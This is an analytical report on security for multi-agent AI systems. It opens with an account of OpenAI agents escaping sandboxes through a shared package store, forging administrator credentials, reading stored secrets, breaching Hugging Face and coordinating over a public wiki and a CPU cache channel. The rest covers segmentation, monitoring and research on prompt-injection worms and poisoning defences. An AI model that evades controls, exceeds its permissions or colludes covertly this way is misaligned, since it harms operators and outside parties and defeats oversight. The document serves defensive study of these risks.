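OpenAI's own systems remained exposed for another week. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found that earlier agents had left material for forging credentials in a part of the store anyone could read. They used it to make themselves administrators again. Agents also got from the store into the surrounding cloud systems, and that day they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

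An alert about unusual activity led responders to begin shutting down the ExploitGym runs that evening. In the first hours of 20 July, they disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. They also contacted Hugging Face about credentials found in the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, which suggested that both companies were looking at the same incident.

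OpenAI then blocked the sandboxes' access to the package store and later removed the store from that environment. Unlike the measures of 5–6 July, this took away the service the agents had been using to communicate. By then, 69 days had passed since the first note and 23 since the alert that led to no action.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI concluded that blocking direct internet access is not enough if sandboxes can reach and exploit services that have it. The company is limiting outbound traffic from its research clusters to approved destinations and closing indirect routes through shared services, cloud systems and private network links. High-risk agents are not allowed internet access, even indirectly, except through a service that supplies cached web content for specific tasks. Other controls should prevent an agent, or a service it has taken over, from changing its own network limits.

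High-risk code must also run in virtual machines with two independent layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. If each layer missed one attack in 20 and they failed independently, one attack in 400 would get past both. This calculation doesn't apply to a service that both layers permit, such as a package store, because a message left there looks like permitted traffic to both.

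For communication between agents, the changes to shared services therefore matter more. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing these services. The web cache needs as much attention as the package store did, because in May agents used OpenAI's existing cache to set up their own relay on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI doesn't specify whether agents in different runs will share the new service.

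OpenAI has also changed how it handles alerts. Monitors now read the reasoning of its more capable models during training and evaluation with tools, and the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. Responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, staff would have needed grounds to let the 27 June run continue, which it did because nobody saw a need to stop it.

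OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made this estimate after tuning its monitors to the agents' behaviour. It is also developing ways for its models to test the boundaries continuously. METR's investigation didn't cover the remedies, so the evidence that they work comes from OpenAI alone.

### Channels outside the package store

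A separate group of agents communicated through a public website. The researchers behind collusion.wiki uncovered this activity and found about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names, mostly on a German wiki that people had edited only 20 times in the previous decade. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that OpenAI considers the activity unrelated to Hugging Face, and the researchers also think the agents were different.

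The agents had timed research questions to answer and were meant to have read-only access to the internet. They found a way to write through that access, so a link designed to be one-way worked in both directions. Many had the same questions as earlier agents, and they shared answers on the wiki. The researchers attribute the posts to OpenAI's internal agents because of the names, the internet addresses and the scale of the activity. They can't see the agents' reasoning, and they don't know whether the task was part of training or a test. Visits from addresses registered to OpenAI began on 21 June, and the posting almost stopped the next day.

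Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reports that isolated test agents at OpenAI communicated through shared processor hardware, with no network or shared files.

### How far the evidence can be trusted

The evidence for the attack is strong. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, and the two companies later matched credentials and an external account that the agents had used. METR read the agents' messages and reasoning from the same days.

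The account of events before July depends much more on OpenAI's own statements. METR saw only one transcript from before the rebuild, which shows an agent discovering an earlier message board. OpenAI is the source for the 12 May note, the 27 June decision and the clean-up figures. It has little obvious reason to invent its own failures, but it could have left some out or made them sound less serious.

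METR's access was unusually broad for an outside investigator but still limited. Its three investigators spent six days on site. They could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they couldn't run the research model that had done most of the damage. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could redact any non-public information except the basic terms of the investigation. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. It didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check the claims in it.

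METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), so it used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse most of them. The same model powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the analysis agents made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and it couldn't rule out that the analysis agents had misled it.

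The counts are probably the right order of magnitude. METR traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their authors and estimated that its transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the main board. Its descriptions of how agents organised themselves are less certain because they depend more on the analysis agents' summaries.

### Was communication the problem?

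OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to a few sub-agents and exchange information with them through an official tool, and it doesn't consider communication between agents inherently problematic. In July, agents with unrelated tasks communicated through a channel that nobody had provided for this purpose. OpenAI thinks the same training led to this behaviour. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply.

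This position is consistent with segmentation, which doesn't try to eliminate communication either. But it means a company that trains agents to collaborate should expect some of them to look for collaborators even when it hasn't provided any.

Security engineer Marius Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, sees a familiar security failure. He points out that OpenAI isolated its agents and then gave them all access to a shared component with a network connection. He adds that designers of modern sandboxes assume somebody will eventually break out, and faults OpenAI's operations for not preparing for this.

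The sequence of events largely supports his account. The agents didn't need a flaw to leave the first notes, and staff had at least two chances to act before July. But he gives less weight to how quickly the agents adapted. They had a new message board within two days of testing resuming, whereas an ordinary program that loses its login stops working until someone repairs it.

*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, makes the opposite complaint. It argues that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly prosaic when it isn't, and objects that the technical report contains almost no verbatim reasoning from the models or from employees. The companion post does quote the agents. Neither the report nor the companion post explains why the staff on call thought the June run could continue, which is a serious gap in an account of how the response failed. *The Hugging Face attack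 surprised me*, a personal post by one of METR's investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot, and OpenAI uses the same phrase.

Better-behaved models would have helped. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. If that reduction had applied to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained. Seven would have done much less than 700, but a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and posted them for everyone.

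A later experiment suggests that the problem extends beyond OpenAI's research model. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* describes a test by the company AE Studio, in which coding agents had to repair a pricing service while guarding a secret token. A forum of 24 other agents offered them the solution if they handed over the token and ran a setup script. Across 181 trials, the coding agents gave up the token in 15% and ran the script in 24%, compared with 2% and 0% on ordinary forums.

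The results depended heavily on the model. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every such request in 50 trials, while two cheaper models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, accounted for much of the leaked material. AE Studio's chief scientist, Diogo de Lucena, advises people to assume that outsiders can obtain anything a model can access.

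## How is a multi-agent system divided into segments?

A diagram showing only OpenAI's agents would have shown no links between them, because it would have left out the package store they shared. Anyone who segments a system therefore has to list its services as well as its agents. The next steps are to sort the agents into groups, write down the links they need, block all other links and enforce these restrictions at several layers.

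The example in this section, including its probabilities, is invented. Suppose the invoice office has grown to twelve agents. Four intake agents read what suppliers send by e-mail, web form, chat and scanned post. Four analysis agents decide what to do about it. One of them, the case agent, receives everything from intake and consults the other three, which handle records, tax and fraud. Four action agents carry out the decision: a dispatcher, a payments agent, a calendar agent and a reply agent that writes to suppliers. By default, any agent can message any other, which gives 12 × 11 = 132 one-way links.

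### Listing agents, services and links

The inventory has to cover what each agent reads and what it can do, since a list of names wouldn't tell anyone which links are dangerous. Jing and colleagues sort the research on agent safety by five boundaries where isolation can fail, and these boundaries also make a workable form for an inventory. The form for the payments agent might look like this:

| Boundary | What to write down | Payments agent |
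|---|---|---|
| User and agent | Who can give it requests | No person directly |
| Agent and tool | Which tools it can call, with what permissions | The bank's interface, to create transfers |
| Agent and execution | Which actions take effect without a check | Transfers under €500 |
| Agent and agent | Which agents can message it | All eleven others |
| System and environment | What outside content and stored data it can read or change | Supplier register, common folder |

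The fourth row shows a problem, because the payments agent needs messages only from the dispatcher. The fifth row shows that the common folder needs its own entry, as do databases, queues, log collectors and admin interfaces.

Zhang points out that agents are often short-lived and receive their identities only when they start. The operator can't list such agents by name in advance, but can list the kinds of agent that each agent may create and what each kind may contact. A new agent of an unlisted kind should start with no links.

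The operator then compares the list with network traffic and port scans, which may turn up channels that nobody remembered.

### Sorting agents into groups

An agent's segment depends mainly on whether outsiders can write the text it reads and on what it can change. *AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents*, a guidance page from Amazon Web Services, proposes three tiers based on risk: public, internal operational and privileged. The office's groups follow the same reasoning. Its intake agents read text from outsiders and can change almost nothing. Its action agents can move money or write to suppliers, so they should never read outsiders' original wording.

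Grouping agents by department would be easier to administer but less useful. The e-mail agent and the payments agent both work for the accounts department. If they shared a segment, a malicious invoice could lead the e-mail agent to trigger a payment with a single message.

Some agents don't fit into one segment. The reply agent belongs with the action agents because it sends mail, but it needs to know what a supplier asked before it can answer. If it reads the original message, a compromise can start inside the action group, bypassing every boundary meant to stop it. The office could have the case agent pick a reply template and the reply agent fill in the invoice number and date. A person would have to answer any question the templates don't cover.

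AWS warns against defending only the agents that face outsiders and trusting all the internal ones. This warning also applies within a group. If the four agents in each group could all message one another, and five links connected the groups, the office would have 41 links, and a compromised e-mail agent could still reach all eleven others.

### Writing the permitted list

The office's work requires these links:

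| From | To | Links | What may pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four intake agents | Case agent | 4 | Details taken from a supplier's message |
| Case agent and its three colleagues | Each other, always through the case agent | 6 | Questions and answers about a case |
| Case agent | Dispatcher | 1 | A decision to act |
| Dispatcher | Payments, calendar and reply agents | 3 | One task for the agent concerned |

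That makes 14 links. Each entry should also name a person who is responsible for the link and can explain why the work needs it. Under default deny, the other 118 don't need their own rules.

A compromised e-mail agent can now contact one agent directly instead of eleven. It can still reach eight in total, because a message can travel through the case agent to the rest of the analysis group and through the dispatcher to the whole action group. Only the other three intake agents are out of reach.

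The longer route still helps if malicious instructions sometimes fail to get through. Suppose each hop passes one on with probability 0.5, independently of the others. In the open office, the e-mail agent can message the payments agent directly, so one attempt by the shortest route succeeds with probability 0.5. In the segmented office, the instruction must go through the case agent and then the dispatcher to reach the payments agent, and it gets through all three hops with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. The experiments with longer routes showed that real hops aren't always independent and that agents can reinforce an instruction along the way.

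#### Replies

The list has no links for replies between groups. If the dispatcher can't tell the case agent that a transfer failed, the analysis group gets no notice that the supplier is still unpaid. Adding a return link for each of the eight one-way links brings the total to 22, but it also lets the e-mail agent reach all eleven other agents again.

The protection then depends on what the return links can carry. A reply limited to "done" or "failed" cannot carry an instruction. Designers can easily overlook return links, because an ordinary web request always brings back a response. A link listed as one-way may therefore carry text in both directions unless someone restricts the response or uses a one-way queue.

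### Enforcing the list

Programs that the agents can't change have to enforce the rules, since a compromised agent could ignore them if they were only in its own instructions. No single layer blocks every way around the rules.

#### Network

Network rules allow or block connections by address and port. AWS suggests giving each trust zone its own virtual network or set of firewall rules, and opening only the required paths between zones. If the e-mail agent tries to connect to the payments agent and no path is open between them, the network drops the connection regardless of the message's content.

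These rules apply only to traffic that crosses the network. Many agent frameworks can run a whole team inside one program, and messages between those agents never reach a firewall. For the rules to apply, the operator would first have to run the groups separately. *Multi-Agent Isolation and Segmentation*, a draft control from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, requires each agent to have its own runtime, memory and workspace, which other agents can't read or modify without authorisation.

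The network also can't distinguish between programs that use the same permitted path. If the chat agent and a reporting program run on the same machine, a rule that allows traffic from that machine's address allows traffic from both programs.

#### Identity

If each agent has its own identity, the dispatcher can accept requests from the case agent and refuse them from anyone else. AWS advises operators to give each agent a policy that lists who may call it, because otherwise any agent that can reach it over the network can give it instructions.

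OWASP (2025), a non-profit best known for its lists of software security risks, covers the same problem in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, under insecure communication between agents (ASI07). The developer Velida, in *Preventing Insecure Inter-Agent Communication in AI Agents*, quotes the entry's guidelines and sketches how they would apply to three agents that handle health data. The first guideline calls for each agent to have its own credentials and for both sides of a connection to prove who they are, so that someone who takes over one agent can't then pose as another.

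Identity checks fail when agents share a login, as OpenAI's sandboxes did. Such checks are also harder to set up for agents than for servers. Zhang observes that the usual protocols attach identity to fairly stable entities such as servers and users, while an agent may exist for only a few minutes and act on behalf of another agent. In that case, the agent's name doesn't show whose authority it has.

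Operators can check an agent's identity when it calls a tool as well as when it sends a message. AWS describes a policy engine that blocks a tool call if the calling agent belongs to the wrong zone, even if the agent has reached the tool. In the office, this would keep the case agent from calling the bank's interface. It might not stop a harmful combination of permitted calls, which FINOS lists as a threat to such systems. For example, one agent may be allowed to change a supplier's bank details and another to pay the supplier.

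#### Messages

A gateway can check what a message contains. The office puts one between the case agent and the dispatcher, and it accepts only an invoice number, a supplier number, an amount, a currency and an action from a short list. The message has no field for free text or for a bank account, and the payments agent looks up the account in the supplier register. An instruction hidden in an invoice can't pass through in its original words, but a fraudulent amount still can.

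Suppose 5% of the attacks that reach this gateway get through, compared with 50% on the unguarded link. One attempt on the payments agent now succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0125, or one in 80. But an outsider can send more than one invoice, and with a hundred independent attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9875¹⁰⁰, or about 72%.

About half of those attempts would reach the gateway, and it would refuse 47 or 48 of them. The refusals would warn the operator. AWS's *Secure multi-agent orchestration* recommends circuit breakers, which cut off a failing part of a system before the failure spreads. If the gateway closed the link at the fifth refusal, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding would drop to about 12%, however many invoices they sent.

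An attacker who can't steal money could still trip the breaker on purpose and hold up every payment. Honest mistakes would also count towards the five refusals. If someone reopens the link without finding the cause, the attacker gets another five chances.

A fixed format is harder to impose on the links from intake because the case agent may need to know what a supplier wrote. Velida's sample code checks that a reply contains the expected type of data and isn't too long. Velida acknowledges that an instruction hidden in a field would pass these checks, and suggests scanning for known injection patterns. Scanning helps against familiar wording but probably not against an attacker who has seen the scanner's rules.

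#### Signatures and encryption

ASI07 also calls for agents to sign their messages and attach a *nonce*, a value used only once. The receiver can use the signature to check whether anyone has altered the message, and the nonce to recognise an old message that someone has sent again. AWS particularly recommends signing messages that wait in a queue, since encrypting the connection doesn't protect them there.

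A signature protects only the fields it covers. In Velida's sample, the receiver rejects a message if it is more than five minutes old or if its nonce has appeared before, but the sender signs only the content and the conversation context. Someone who captured a message could give it a new time and nonce, and the signature would still be valid. The sender should also sign the time and nonce, along with the recipient's name so that nobody can redirect the message to another agent.

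Encryption conflicts with segmentation because a gateway can't check the fields of a message it can't read. Zhang wants intermediaries to deliver messages without being able to read or change them. Cisco describes a similar agent gateway, in which agents encrypt the content themselves.

The office could have the case agent sign each request to the dispatcher and encrypt it so that both the dispatcher and the gateway can read it. A compromised gateway could then read or withhold requests, but it couldn't alter an amount without invalidating the signature. Zhang's arrangement is better for a link that carries personal data and needs no inspection.

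#### Discovery

Agents sometimes look for helpers in a directory. Under A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, each agent publishes a card listing its name, skills and authentication requirements. An intake agent that searches the office's directory should find only the case agent. ServiceNow's agents could recruit unsuitable helpers because the platform made agents discoverable by default.

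AWS advises operators to accept A2A connections only from coordinators whose cards show the expected identity and trust level. On its own, this check gives limited protection because, as Zhang notes, A2A doesn't require agents to prove their claimed identity cryptographically. *OWASP ASI07*, a guide to that OWASP entry by the security vendor PointGuard AI, calls for signed cards and a directory that verifies its listings.

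Velida's design hardcodes the list of operations each agent supports in the orchestrator, so adding an operation requires redeploying the orchestrator. Velida considers this a shortcoming and proposes loading the list from a central store. When a list defines what agents are permitted to do, hardcoding it is partly a safeguard, because a compromised agent can't widen the list while the system is running. A central store would need equally strict rules about who can change it.

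Leaving an agent out of the directory doesn't block access to it. The e-mail agent may have the payments agent's address in an old message, so the network and identity rules still have to apply.

#### Memory

Jing and colleagues cite work on an attack in which poisoned shared memory later makes an agent leak data. They also note that the damage is much harder to undo once memory is involved than in a single-agent system.

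The office should give each group its own memory. The case agent can read what intake has stored, but the action agents can't. Each entry should record which agent wrote it and when, so that the operator can remove everything a compromised agent has written since a certain date. The operator will need to search separately for conclusions that other agents drew from those entries.

Jing and colleagues suggest that divided memory, separate privileges and monitored connections may be more durable than filtering prompts. They base this on the direction of recent research and haven't measured it. Divided memory can't stop an agent that is allowed to read a memory from copying harmful content out of it. If the case agent summarises a poisoned note and sends the summary to the fraud agent, the harmful content arrives through an approved link.

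The table shows how the layers would handle five events in the office, assuming that each group runs on its own network.

| Event | Network | Identity | Messages | Discovery | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The e-mail agent connects directly to the payments agent | Blocks it | Blocks it | No effect, because the connection avoids the gateway | No effect if it knows the address | No effect |
| A thief uses the case agent's credentials from an office laptop | Blocks it | No effect | Blocks badly formed requests | No effect | No effect |
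| The payments agent reads a planted note in the common folder | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Blocks it if the folder is divided |
| A malicious instruction travels by permitted links | No effect | No effect | Blocks most attempts | No effect | No effect |
| A supplier sends a plausible but false invoice | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The last event needs a different kind of control, such as comparing the invoice with the delivery or having a person approve large amounts.

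### Keeping control traffic separate

None of the fourteen links should carry control traffic, which needs its own interface, network and credentials.

Cisco's gateway is similarly divided into a control plane, which registers agents, handles authentication and renews the agents' credentials, and a data plane, which forwards their messages. Operators of such a product should still check whether agents can reach the control plane, since both planes may run in the same installation.

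Permissions to manage workflows are easy to set too broadly. AWS describes systems in which any account can start, stop or modify any workflow. In the office, the case agent's account could then remove the gateway from the payment workflow without sending a forbidden message. The case agent needs permission only to start the payment workflow.

The permitted list needs the same protection. AWS recommends keeping workflow definitions as code. The office could keep its list as code too, so that every change leaves a record and needs a second person's approval. An agent that writes code for the company shouldn't be able to approve changes to the list.

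### Shared services and outbound access

The permitted list doesn't restrict the common folder, which still connects all twelve agents. The office could set up one folder that intake can write to and the case agent can only read, and a separate folder for the action agents.

Services that people don't usually think of as storage need the same treatment. Each segment should have its own copy of a package store, and agents should be able to download packages but not upload files or create directories. Agents can be allowed to write to a log but not read it. For any service, the test is whether an agent can change something in it that an agent in another segment can see. A shared cache may fail this test even if it is read-only, because an item arrives faster if another agent has already requested it. That channel is slow and awkward compared with a shared folder, so most operators could reasonably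 deal with it last.

Outbound access also needs a list of permitted destinations. The payments agent has to contact the bank. The reply agent has to contact the mail server, and it can send only to addresses in the supplier register. The agents that read scanned post and web forms have no reason to contact the public internet. If the company uses an outside model provider, it can route the agents' model requests through a program that contacts only that provider.

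The restrictions have to cover services as well as agents, as they do in OpenAI's redesign.

An agent limited to a list of approved websites can still send data out if one of them lets anyone post, as the German wiki did. Allowing only downloads reduces the problem, but an agent can also put data in the address of a page it requests. A service that supplies stored copies of approved pages keeps such requests from reaching the website.

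### Testing the blocked links

One forgotten connection can remove most of the protection that segmentation provides. If the contractor's test connection runs from the e-mail agent's machine to the payments agent, a malicious instruction can again arrive in one hop. A single attempt then succeeds with a probability of at least 0.5, compared with 0.0125 by the guarded route.

The office therefore has to test the 118 links that should fail as well as the 14 that should work. A script can try all of them after every update. It should try each one at the network layer and again with valid credentials, because an identity check could otherwise hide a firewall rule that someone left open.

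AWS has tools that automatically check for configuration changes. Their ready-made rules find general mistakes, such as ports open to the public, but the operator has to write custom rules to detect a connection between two trust zones. AWS also notes that monitoring often covers the health of individual agents but misses unexpected paths or sudden increases in messages between them. In the office, a message from the tax agent to the calendar agent should raise an alarm even if both agents appear to work normally.

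### How the published guidance compares

The guidance used above comes from sources with quite different standing, and none of it is an adopted technical standard.

| Guidance | Status | What it offers on segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's Top 10, entries ASI07 and ASI08 | Peer-reviewed community framework, December 2025 | Protection for messages between agents, and a description of failures that spread |
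| AWS | A vendor's advice | Three trust tiers, seven steps and five levels of maturity |
| FINOS | An industry control, still marked as in development | Two requirements, without a method |
| Zhang | One person's internet draft, with an expiry date of 20 July 2026 | An analysis of risks and of gaps in current protocols |

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) introduces ASI07 with forged messages that misdirected whole clusters of agents, and ASI08 with false signals that did increasing damage in automated pipelines. According to SC Media, such compromises can spread across connected agents faster than people can reason about them.

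The first five ASI07 guidelines mostly address attackers who forge, alter, resend or watch messages. They are worth following, but they don't stop a compromised agent from sending a correctly signed message over an encrypted connection. ASI08 is closer to the purpose of segmentation. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08* lists isolation boundaries, short-lived credentials and circuit breakers between the agent that plans and the agent that acts. PointGuard AI sells products for several of these measures, but the measures don't depend on those products.

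FINOS has the strictest wording. It says that operators "MUST" isolate agents and "MUST" authenticate and segment the communication between them. FINOS applies this control at all four of its data sensitivity levels, so even a company whose agents handle only public information couldn't skip it. But FINOS doesn't specify how many segments are enough or how an auditor should test them, so a company with two segments and a hundred links between them could claim to comply.

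Zhang's draft has the least official weight. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the rules printed on it say to cite it only as work in progress. It is still useful for checking the other documents, because it explains where the protocols they rely on fall short.

AWS gives the most practical detail, though it names its own products at nearly every step. Its maturity levels describe how a company might improve over time. The right-hand column applies them to the invented office:

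| Level | Main features | What changes in the office |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | A flat network, with no check on who sent a message | Nothing, and all 132 links work |
| 2. Emerging | Network groups for trust tiers, but broad permissions | The e-mail agent can't contact the payments agent directly |
| 3. Defined | Signed messages between zones, input checks and circuit breakers | The gateway refuses badly formed requests and can close the link |
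| 4. Proactive | Rules on tool calls, structured discovery and monitoring for unusual activity | The bank's interface accepts calls only from the payments agent |
| 5. Optimized | Continuous checks for unauthorised links and rehearsed responses | An alarm goes off if someone reopens a blocked link |

The order of the levels is debatable. Message signing comes before restricting who can call the bank's interface, although only the restriction would directly limit the damage from a compromised agent. Continuous checks for unauthorised links come last, although AWS includes them among the seven steps for setting up trust zones. The office can run its script of 118 tests on the day it writes the permitted list and has little reason to wait until the fourth level.

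## How well does segmentation contain a compromised agent, and what does it cost?

The invoice office's script can confirm that 118 links are closed, but not how much harm this prevents. Closing links might reduce the number of agents a compromised one can reach, slow an attack, or stop it. The evidence for each effect is different, and most of it comes from related defences rather than tests of fixed segments.

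### Reach, delay and prevention

If the list of links is complete, the diagram shows how much segmentation reduces a compromised agent's reach. In the invented twelve-agent office, a compromised e-mail agent could reach eight others instead of eleven. In an experiment with real lamps, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (*Airlock*, 2026) had agents prepare three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar, then corrupted a booking. All the language models tested accepted the false entry in every run where they read it. When the agent that planned for the whole building accepted it, at least six others went on to work from the false plan.

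The lobby's controller never read the calendar, and its lamps ran as normal. But the controller was an ordinary program with a fixed schedule, and no run connected it to the calendar for comparison, so the test illustrates the benefit of having no link between the two but doesn't measure it.

*Contagion Networks* (2026) compared two arrangements of the same three agents, which judged one another's answers and adjusted their own strategies. Influence faded along a chain and grew when every agent judged every other. The variety of strategies fell by only 0.9% to 1.6% in the fully connected version, and the experiment had no attacker.

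There is less evidence that segmentation slows an attack, and a delay helps only if someone acts during it. A malicious instruction needs one message to get from the e-mail agent to the payments agent in the open office and three in the segmented one. If each agent takes 20 seconds to process a message, the operator has a minute to react instead of 20 seconds.

That is too short for most people, though it may be long enough for a program. In a second smart-home test by Zhan and colleagues, an alert came 15 seconds after an assistant started working with a corrupted schedule. By then, 15 of 81 tasks were contaminated and seven wrong lamp commands had gone out. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that fast, adaptive attacks can outrun a manual response. It argues that segmentation can stop them when combined with measures such as revoking credentials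 and rebuilding stored data.

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), which studies malicious text that copies itself from agent to agent, comes closest to directly testing whether segmentation stops an attack. With messaging switched off, the worm stayed in the agent it had already infected but couldn't spread. This is an extreme case, because it removes all messaging links instead of allowing only those on an approved list. The infection also survived in files that the agent reloads on a schedule, so restoring messaging without cleaning those files would presumably let the worm spread again.

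*Bounded Agents* (2026) offers a proof instead of an experiment. Each resource r gets a score, blast(r), between 0 and 1 for the damage its misuse could do. An agent p with permissions S(p) can then misuse at most

{ r in S(p) : blast(r) ≤ ceiling − budget already used }

Suppose a sub-agent has permission to use the supplier register, the mail server and the bank, which would use 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 of its budget. If the budget has a ceiling of 0.5 and 0.1 is already used, the sub-agent has 0.4 left and cannot use the bank, even though it has permission. When an agent delegates work, the permissions can only shrink and the used budget can only grow, so a sub-agent can never use a system that its parent cannot.

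The guarantee depends on accurate scores. If someone had scored the bank at 0.3, the sub-agent could have used it. The formula also counts only the resources the sub-agent can use itself. The sub-agent might need none of them to send its parent a false report, which could still lead the parent to misuse its own resources.

### Cutting links after an attack has begun

Fixed segments limit every agent all the time. Other defences leave the links between agents open until one looks suspicious, then change those links. These reactive defences are easier to test, and researchers have measured them in more detail.

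#### G-Safeguard

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checks the whole system after each round of conversation. It turns every message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A neural network then combines each agent's numbers with those of the agents that send messages to it, and estimates the probability that the agent is an attacker. For the next round, the program removes all outgoing links from the agents it flags, so they can still receive messages but can't send any.

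Most tests used groups of agents that answered quiz questions over several rounds while attackers in the group argued for wrong answers. Other tests used malicious tool instructions and false memories. Wang and colleagues report the share of agents that behaved maliciously or gave a wrong answer, so their figure includes ordinary mistakes.

In a star network of DeepSeek-V3 agents answering common-sense questions, 25% of the agents were wrong before the discussion. After three rounds, 74% were wrong without the defence and 29% with it, so the defence prevented most of the spread. The detector was trained on groups of eight agents but also worked in larger ones. The defence cut the final share of wrong agents from 51% to 12% in a group of 65, and from 23% to 2% in a group of 80.

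G-Safeguard made results worse when the attack came through tools and the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku. It raised the final rate in all four layouts, for example from 17% to 25% in the star. This might be because the detector was trained only on conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents, but it recognised attackers among Claude agents well in the memory tests.

#### INFA-Guard

G-Safeguard looks for the original attackers, but Zhou and colleagues found that this is not enough. When a defence dealt with the attackers but not the agents they had infected, the final rate was 11% higher in memory attacks and 30% higher in tool attacks than when it dealt with both.

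Their system, INFA-Guard, therefore estimates how likely each agent is to be an attacker and how likely it is to be infected. It uses the agent's latest message, the change since the previous round and the average over all rounds. It also uses the connections between agents, because an infected agent must have been infected by a neighbour. If a flagged agent has no flagged neighbours, INFA-Guard either clears it or treats its most suspicious neighbour as the source of the infection.

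INFA-Guard replaces attackers with copies of the agent it considers least suspicious, and it has a language model rewrite the replies of infected agents. This keeps the links intact. The table shows the share of malicious or wrong agents after three rounds in randomly wired groups running on GPT-4o-mini:

| Attack | No defence | AgentSafe | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers, common sense | 59.3% | 55.6% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
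| False answers, general knowledge | 41.0% | 35.4% | 17.5% | 15.0% |
| False answers, mathematics | 18.0% | 31.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Malicious tool instructions | 67.5% | 12.0% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| False memories | 38.3% | 24.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |

Part of INFA-Guard's lead may have little to do with containment. GPT-4o, which is stronger than the agents' own model, rewrote replies and was prompted to give the correct answer. On quiz questions, that would lower the error rate even without an attack.

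The replacement step also suits quiz agents better than office agents, because quiz agents are largely interchangeable and INFA-Guard copies an agent's role, memory and tools along with its model. If it replaced the e-mail agent with a copy of the payments agent, no agent would read the e-mail, and an agent with access to the bank would be in the intake segment. An operator who combines the two defences should allow replacements only from a clean copy of the same agent.

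Of the three defences in the table, AgentSafe is the closest to fixed segmentation. It restricts which agents see sensitive data and checks their identities, although it does this through prompts. It worked well against malicious tool instructions, and beat INFA-Guard on these when the agents ran on Qwen3 (0.3% against 3.7%). But it barely reduced false answers to common-sense questions, and in mathematics it did worse than no defence. This roughly fits the earlier distinction between instructions and false beliefs, since an access rule can block a forbidden action but doesn't check whether a permitted claim is true.

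#### False alarms

Neither set of results shows how often the defence flags an honest agent. Wang and colleagues report their detector's accuracy, which is mostly above 75% even for the models it handles least well, but that figure counts missed attackers and false alarms together. Zhou and colleagues describe a step that clears isolated suspects, but they don't report how many mistakes remain after it.

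False alarms can outnumber real ones. Suppose one of twelve agents is an attacker and the detector judges each agent correctly with probability 0.8. On average it flags 0.8 attackers and 11 × 0.2 = 2.2 honest agents per check, so nearly three-quarters of the agents it flags are honest. A quiz group can still vote after losing two honest members, but every payment would stop if the office lost the case agent's outgoing links.

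Zhou and colleagues also tested AgentXposed-Kick, a defence that isolates any agent it classifies as malicious. With GPT-4o-mini agents, it raised the error rate in mathematics from 18.0% to 35.7%. Isolating harmless agents by mistake could explain the increase, but this can't be confirmed from the figures.

#### When the message has already arrived

Even a perfect detector may act too late. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents are already compromised by the time G-Safeguard finds an attacker, and INFA-Guard must observe at least one round first. Zhan and colleagues tested this by giving every defence the same correct alert and comparing only the responses. Their workflows had seven agents at three sites. The agents in these runs were fixed programs, so the researchers knew exactly which data each fault had contaminated.

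| Response to the alert | Runs with no harmful action afterwards | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the flagged agent's outgoing links, as G-Safeguard does | 12 of 54 | 100% |
| Stop the flagged agent's team | 15 of 54 | 99% |
| Block all protected actions | 54 of 54 | 65% |
| Stop all tasks downstream | 54 of 54 | 38% |
| Airlock: quarantine everything contaminated | 54 of 54 | 83% |
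| Airlock: block only the routes to protected actions | 54 of 54 | 100% |

Cutting the source's links failed in most runs because other agents had already read its output. Airlock records which agent read what. After an alert, it uses that record to trace the contaminated data and block the actions that data could still affect. In the meeting-room test, which included GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 and Opus 5.5, it let through no wrong lamp command or announcement after the alert. Its more selective mode also let an assistant answer five of six questions, whereas quarantine silenced the assistant completely.

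These results are impressive, but the test conditions were favourable. The experimenters supplied most of the alerts, the attackers didn't try to evade the system, and every message and protected action had to pass through Airlock's own software. Activity on an undocumented channel would not have appeared in the record.

### What permitted links still carry

A gateway usually judges one message at a time. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in multi-agent systems, points out that inputs that are acceptable separately can become unsafe in combination. In *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) built attacks of this kind by pairing an innocent-looking phrase in a user's request with hidden text in the instructions of a single compromised agent. The attack takes effect only when the system sends the request to that agent.

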